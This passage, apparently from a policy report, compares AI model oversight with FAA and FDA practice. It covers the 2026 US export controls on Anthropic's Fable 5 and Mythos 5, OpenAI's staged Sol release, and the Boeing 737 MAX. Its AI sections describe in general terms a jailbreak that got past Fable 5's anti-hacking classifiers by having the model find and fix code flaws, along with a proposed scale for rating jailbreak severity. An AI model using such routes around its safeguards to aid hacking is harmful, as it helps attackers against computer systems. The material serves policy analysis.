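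How far the argument holds in 2026 depends on whether the government keeps what it learns. Experience builds up in an office when skilled staff stay and when other researchers can read and correct their work. CAISI has lost two directors and other staff in a year, and it no longer publishes. UK AISI is a better example of the voluntary approach. It has eight times the money, which helps explain why it appears in most of the cases where testing changed something.

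The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, has proposed changes that would keep much of the present arrangement. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), its plan for strengthening Executive Order 14409, starts from the view that the public should not have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the private companies that test models alongside governments. It objects that safety claims still rest on tests that developers run themselves or buy from firms they choose. A clearinghouse would accredit and fund the testers, so that a firm could report unfavorable results without fear of losing its next contract.

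The proposal addresses who pays the examiner, which the government institutes have already settled for themselves. It would do less about access, because an accredited and independently funded tester would still need the developer's permission to examine a model, and a developer that objected to a particular tester could withhold permission until the model was released. To prevent that, someone would have to give developers a reason to admit accredited testers, for instance by refusing government contracts for models that no accredited tester had examined.

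## The US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

The Trump administration took two steps that no American government had taken before. Ten days after President Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which the public was already using. Two weeks later, it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another model.

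### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it for cyber defence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

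On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. According to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), the administration had the NSA look at Amazon's findings. At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and the models stayed up.

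At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national, including those in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

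Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sends privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

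Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that one occurred. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's probable reading "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

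On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

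Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of commitments, some of which continued work already under way. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Separately, it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The list includes no penalty for breaking a promise, but Lutnick could respond to a breach with another letter.

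### The delayed release of Sol

Before the restrictions on Anthropic had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

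On 26 June OpenAI opened the strongest version, Sol, to about 20 partners. The company submitted names and the government gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI tested Sol while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got access.

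Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). He also said that officials had raised concerns and the company had resolved them (Quartz, 2026). Neither side has said publicly what the concerns or the changes were. OpenAI had already planned to keep testing and adjusting its safeguards during the preview, so even a full list of changes might not show which ones the government had caused. The case is therefore good evidence that officials can delay a release, but it does little to show that the delay made Sol safer.

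The White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions, and the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. About a week earlier, Lutnick had announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

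### Reasons given and withheld

The administration's main reason for the controls was that the jailbreak gave the public access to Mythos's hacking abilities. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

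Officials also gave other reasons, mostly in private. On the night of the ban, one official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved.

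Each of these worries has a different remedy. A jailbreak requires a better filter, weak government defences require time to strengthen them, and a leak requires giving fewer users access. The letter gave no details of the concern, so Anthropic could not tell from it what would end the ban.

Officials also did not explain why the ban covered citizens of allied countries, when the regulation they cited concerns the intelligence services of a few hostile countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler named CAISI, whose assessment the government has not published. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong",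 which, if true, makes the recall harder to understand.

Both companies called the measures excessive for the problems officials had identified, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic, which argued its case in more detail, said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws in it. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable had written code to exploit a flaw in one instance, but every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result, but the White House official who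 told Politico that the government felt it had "proof" did not produce any.

OpenAI objected mainly to the process, writing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. Sol had found flaws in two web browsers during testing but had not built a complete working attack, so it fell below the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds can't capture every use of a model and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

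### What the pressure achieved

On 12 June, officials made the same demand of Anthropic twice, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The first was a request, which failed, and the models were still running four hours later. After Lutnick backed the demand with penalties, the models were offline in under five hours. Little else had changed between the two demands. The United States had no law on vetting AI models, but officials were still able to shut down a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users.

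The government only had to ask OpenAI. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the Anthropic ban. Fear only partly explains OpenAI's compliance, since the company had reportedly been working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. But Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

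The strength of the threat depends on its legal basis. If a court ruled that remote access is not an export, every developer would risk less by refusing.

It is also unclear how much the pressure improved safety. The visible gain from 18 days without Fable was a filter against one technique, and according to Anthropic's evidence, that technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government may have used the time to repair its own systems, but it has not said so. Export law was also a poor fit because it sorted people by nationality rather than by what they were doing with the model. It did reach internal deployment, which the June order's review does not, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

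### Favour, punishment and secrecy

Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. In this view, without clear rules, this power endangers constitutionally protected speech, and limits on officials are as urgent as limits on developers. The concern about speech is relevant to a dispute over hacking because a company has a motive to please officials who can remove its product without giving reasons. Even without an order, that motive extends to how its models answer political questions.

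Anthropic had already displeased administration officials. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" because it had called for AI regulation. Then the Pentagon demanded a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. Anthropic challenged the label in court. After the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company.

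Hegseth's remark is the best evidence that the controls were a punishment, but Sacks denied any connection, and a good deal of evidence supports him. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. An official said on the first weekend that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and two weeks later OpenAI had to limit Sol, despite being on much better terms with the White House. The two companies were still treated differently, since Anthropic received an order within a day while OpenAI was able to negotiate. That could reflect favouritism, or simply that Fable, unlike Sol, was already publicly available. A published threshold would have let outsiders check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) similarly argued that the department could end the speculation by explaining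 the threat and what would remove it.

Discretion of this kind also gives companies a chance to influence decisions. Nobody has named the five other firms that called officials about Fable. If any were Anthropic's competitors, they helped to remove a rival's best product from the market, which would resemble entry-barrier capture. They may equally have been worried customers. When Sol went on general release, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding with the administration. Nothing suggests that these talks affected the review, but a government that may become a shareholder has a financial interest in when the company's products go on sale.

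Officials have a serious argument for acting without first publishing rules and reasons. A detailed public explanation of a working jailbreak could teach it to attackers, and a jailbreak can spread within hours, whereas ordinary rulemaking takes months. Mayer Brown had legal doubts but acknowledged that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, and that emergency letters do not rule out more precise controls later. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

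This is a fair defence of acting quickly on 12 June, if the danger was what officials believed, but a weaker defence of the silence that followed. The department could publish the level of ability that worries it without publishing the jailbreak, and Mayer Brown suggested a category in the export rules that would serve this purpose. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to justify the suspension to a judge within days, in closed session if necessary. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

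### Why the companies wanted a regulator

A developer can plan for a two-week review that it knows is coming, but neither it nor its customers can plan for an unannounced ban on a Friday afternoon. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to identify all their products that relied on a frontier model and to prepare for controls on other models. Such advice hurts every American developer, including those the government has never restricted.

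Both companies therefore asked for more consistent oversight. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process", and Anthropic wanted strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. By 20 July, after complaints from Silicon Valley about improvised intervention, Bessent had helped draft a plan for a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting standards.

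Anthropic had already started drafting one standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two, and a government using the scale would have had trouble justifying the June recall. That may be because the recall was a mistake. But the companies writing the scale, including the one whose model was recalled, also influence how serious a failure must be before a regulator steps in.

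## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike CAISI, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the legal power to refuse approval. Nobody may sell a new model of airliner for use in the United States until the FAA has approved its design, and the agency can also ground a model already in service. By the time it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing's own employees were doing most of the checking on the agency's behalf. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

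### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA approves aircraft designs through type certification. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. A new version of an already certified aircraft needs only an amended certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Each plane also needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it.

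The government has used private individuals to examine aircraft since at least 1927, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best and the FAA has more work than it can do itself. According to congressional auditors in 1993, that work had increased fivefold in 50 years. For decades the FAA appointed individual company engineers as its representatives, and an FAA official supervised each of them. The company paid their salaries, but they answered to the FAA for the quality of their decisions. One Boeing engineer later told The Seattle Times that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

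The FAA's 2005 rule, *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*, changed this arrangement. The agency would now authorise a company, which would set up a unit of employees to do the delegated work. Boeing and others objected that the FAA still meant to review the choice of unit members. The agency replied that it would do so only until a company had shown that it chose well, and that experienced companies might eventually choose members without review. FAA staff would supervise the company's system more than the individuals in it.

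The FAA kept the authority to decide which tasks to delegate and to suspend or revoke a delegation at any time and for any reason. Unit members had to act as the agency's representatives, independently of their employer. The FAA therefore denied that it was introducing "any type of self-certification".

In practice Boeing selected, paid and managed about 1,500 of these representatives, who dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and six of those were senior. The FAA could not easily revoke Boeing's authorisation because it had nobody to take over the work. By 2018, according to FAA figures, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

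### MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and decided to put new engines on the 737 rather than design a new plane. The engines were too large to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the plane handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the plane carried two.

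Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and held options on 191 more, so the discount could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

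At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing agreed with the approach. Boeing later told the committee that the employees had merely decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that they meant to keep it for internal use.

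The first version of MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and Boeing did not classify it as critical to safety. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that this version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction. Federal guidance allows four seconds for this. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents recorded the finding between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

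Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabiliser further, by up to 2.5 degrees according to The Seattle Times. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

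Within hours of that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS's wider authority because the agency's test pilots had flown with it, but they did not tell the training group. Boeing also did not tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. That office had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated the review to Boeing.

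That transfer was one of many. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing (32 per cent), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent).

Some authorised representatives did part of their job by questioning the safety of MCAS. One asked in 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot on a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing explained these concerns away, and the FAA never learned of them.

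### The crashes and the findings

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated to the computer that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. The same plane had nearly crashed the day before. An extra pilot in the cockpit had realised that the crew could stop the dive by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

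The FAA reminded airlines of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 people aboard. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. The FAA's power to ground the plane was therefore a far stronger threat than anything in Boeing's contract with Southwest, but the agency didn't know enough to use it before the first crash and hesitated to use it afterwards.

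The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. A whistleblower gave the committee a Boeing survey from November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". Its verdict therefore calls for care, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own e-mails and minutes.

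In February 2021, the Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in old models. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* quotes the audit's finding that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. Stricter enforcement of the existing process would not have been enough, because a company could comply with it without the regulator fully understanding the most dangerous system on the plane.

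### Capture, dependence and concealment

A claim of regulatory capture must identify a specific public interest, a departure from it in the industry's favour, and industry action that plausibly caused the departure. The public interest is easier to identify for the 737 MAX than in most cases, because nobody disputes that an airliner should not be able to dive into the ground when one sensor fails. It is harder to determine what caused the departure from that interest.

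Manufacturers worked for more delegation. In 1993 the FAA assigned the subject to a working group of an advisory committee (FAA, *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Delegation System Working Group*, 1993). General Electric's engine business, a member of the committee, was pleased that the 2005 rule preserved the spirit of its recommendations. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2005) called the rule "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry". Of the 36 parties that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions representing FAA staff. Some wanted the agency to hire more inspectors instead.

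The pressure continued after 2005. In 2012 a committee led by Ali Bahrami of the FAA and a Boeing manager made recommendations that led the agency to expand the programme. Bahrami left to work for the aerospace industry's main lobby group, then returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had also lobbied for a law, signed in October 2018, that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. The FAA had approved the MAX 19 months before that law was signed, so the law played no part in the approval.

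The industry wanted the delegation rules, worked for them and got them, which meets much of the third requirement. But the FAA's workload was growing faster than its staff, and Congress repeatedly encouraged it to delegate, so some version of the 2005 rule would probably have passed without the lobbying. The industry's influence is easier to see in details such as who chose the unit members.

The FAA's lack of staff and expertise explains more about MCAS itself. An official with no sympathy for Boeing would still have struggled to check the work of 60 company representatives, and some of the FAA's engineers were new to the job. In an internal survey, one FAA employee compared meeting Boeing to bringing toy guns to a knife fight. The agency depended on Boeing, and a company can benefit from such dependence without having won officials over. It would amount to capture only if the industry had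 worked to keep the agency weak, which would need separate evidence.

Boeing's concealment is evidence against capture, at least of the officials it deceived. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If Boeing had captured the training group, its employees would have had little need to mislead it. They evidently expected that officials who understood MCAS might demand simulator training.

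The best evidence of capture comes from elsewhere in the agency. FAA specialists objected to the way Boeing protected the MAX's rudder cable from engine debris, and to its removal of some lightning protection from the 787. FAA managers overruled them both times. In the internal survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited responded, and unhappy employees may have been the most likely to respond. Managers may also have good reasons for overruling specialists, and neither decision contributed to the crashes.

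The FAA was also reluctant to punish violations. In 2015 it adopted a policy of correcting them through training and counselling where possible, and enforcement actions by its certification office fell by 90 per cent between 2012 and 2019. A 2015 settlement with Boeing let the agency collect up to $24 million in further penalties if the company broke its promises. By June 2019 Boeing had reportedly broken some of them, but the FAA had collected none of this money. In 2021 it collected $5.4 million under the settlement and $1.21 million for two other cases, one of them over pressure on Boeing's unit members. These sums were small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars Boeing stood to lose from a training requirement. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the Democrats who had led the House investigation, still complained of the FAA's "reluctance to consider civil enforcement actions" over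 the MAX.

The evidence supports a finding of weak capture in the FAA's supervision of Boeing. It doesn't show that anyone at the agency knowingly let a dangerous system through as a favour. MCAS got through because Boeing withheld information and the FAA had given up most of its means of checking for itself.

### The safety record under delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to one of the best safety records in transport. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. The FAA had delegated work throughout that period, and other countries' regulators delegate too. If a government tried to hire enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, it might get worse engineers than the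 manufacturers have, and it would certainly be slower.

The figures show that flying can be very safe under delegation. They are weaker evidence that delegation caused the improvement, which also owes much to better pilot training, warning devices and air traffic control. Much of the fall in deaths came before 2009, when the FAA finished introducing the 2005 system. The figures also count only deaths on American airlines, but airlines all over the world fly designs that the FAA approves, and both MAX crashes happened abroad. The 346 deaths are therefore missing from the record that the agency's acting head cited in May 2019, when he told foreign regulators that there had been "one fatality in 10 years".

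In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, FAA unions criticized the agency's plan to move engineers from checking designs in advance to auditing them afterwards. The unions warned that audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature, and that the public would already be flying on the aircraft by the time an audit took place.

### Reform and the return of inspection to Boeing

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It reversed part of the 2005 arrangement by requiring the FAA to approve each new unit member at a large manufacturer and to assign FAA advisers to unit members. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and they face penalties for withholding it or for interfering with unit members. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's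 assumptions about how pilots will respond. These provisions address the concealed test result and the representatives who stayed silent fairly directly. They do less about the shortage of engineers, although Congress authorised money to hire more.

Another provision barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after the end of 2022 unless it had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The MAX has no such system, because the agency had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. During 2022, when two further versions of the MAX looked unlikely to win approval in time, Boeing asked for an exemption. Congress granted it a few days before the deadline, in return for other safety improvements. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same cockpit in all versions of the plane. That may be right, but the exemption also shows how a company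 with thousands of aircraft on order can bargain over a rule after a disaster.

Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general believed "much work remains" even after the first reforms. Three years later, an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced the chances of retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

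In January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused doorway flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory to allow a repair and had not replaced the four bolts securing it. Boeing could not have approved the plane itself, because the FAA had taken over final certification of every new MAX in 2019. But a government inspector at the end of the production line could not see missing bolts behind the cabin wall, and Boeing had no record of the work to prompt a check. Taking over final certification had given the FAA more control over each plane but not enough knowledge of how Boeing built it.

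The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 planes a month, which hurt Boeing more than any fine. In September 2025 it began returning the final checks to Boeing, with company and FAA inspectors issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could certify all its new MAX and 787 planes from the following week, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month.

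The decision covers the final inspection of individual planes and leaves the 2020 act's limits on delegating design work in place. The FAA justified it by saying that the two sets of inspectors had been making similar findings. This is better evidence than the agency had in 2005, when it relied mostly on its general experience of delegation. However, Boeing knew that the agency was comparing results, and two inspectors who look at the same finished plane can miss the same hidden fault. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, argued more convincingly that government inspectors would now have more time to look for defects earlier in production. Defects such as missing bolts are easiest to find at that stage, before the cabin wall covers them.

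## Drug approval and industry fees at the US Food and Drug Administration

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The FDA does more of its own checking than the aviation regulator, because government doctors, chemists and statisticians review the evidence. But since 1992 drug companies have paid much of the cost of these reviews, and in return the agency has promised to finish most of them by a deadline.

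### What a company must prove

The company bears the burden of proof. Before it gives a new compound to people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. Phase 1 trials then test for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people, and phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients. In phase 3, researchers typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a placebo and compare the two groups. The company must name an endpoint beforehand, which is the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded, such as survival or a score on a memory test.

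The company's application includes data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can repeat the analysis. Inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The agency may consult a committee of outside experts, though it need not follow their vote. If it does not approve the drug, it sends the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application, and the company may try again. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still withdraw its approval or require a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

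How well a review constrains companies depends heavily on what happens if the agency runs out of time. Under a 1938 law, companies could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock each time. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and ended automatic approval, so a late review now keeps a drug off the market. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, an AI developer may go ahead after the government's 30 days, even if the testers haven't finished.

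### How the power to refuse shapes research

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also wrote *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. He argues that the agency's power to reject drugs has much of its effect years before a company applies for approval. A firm may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, and it loses that money if the FDA rejects the drug. It therefore asks officials early on which patients, comparisons and endpoints they would accept, and it abandons drugs that it expects to fail. A count of formal refusals would miss most of this effect. Carpenter adds that the FDA helped define what counts as good evidence. Its rules did much to shape the three-phase sequence of trials and the legal concept of a well-controlled trial, and regulators abroad adopted similar rules.

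In Carpenter's account, this power rests on reputation. Doctors prescribe new drugs and Congress defers to the agency because they believe that it is expert and protects patients. Officials guard that reputation, and they have particular reason to fear approving a drug that later kills people. An industry should find it hard to win over a regulator whose reputation depends on its willingness to reject drugs. But the FDA has other audiences too. In the late 1980s people with AIDS attacked it for being slow, as the companies had long done, and delay also began to hurt its reputation. The theory is hard to refute, since concern for reputation can explain either a cautious decision or a quick one. It does suggest that a regulator will worry most about the mistakes its audiences can see.

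### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in the first year to $573,500 by 2004 (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, 2005), and had passed $4 million by 2025. In return, the FDA promised to act on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which are expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and has been ten since 1997. Since 2012, the review period for entirely new drugs has begun 60 days after the company applies.

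The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug as well as by approving it, so the law puts pressure on the timing of a decision and only indirectly on its content. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) trace this pressure to the FDA's risk of losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its goals. A missed deadline is visible immediately, but the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear and may never be traced to that decision.

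The law also expires every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to bargain with the FDA over how it will review their drugs. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry and sends the result to Congress, which has little time to rewrite the deal before the money for reviewers runs out. The FDA consults patient and consumer groups separately.

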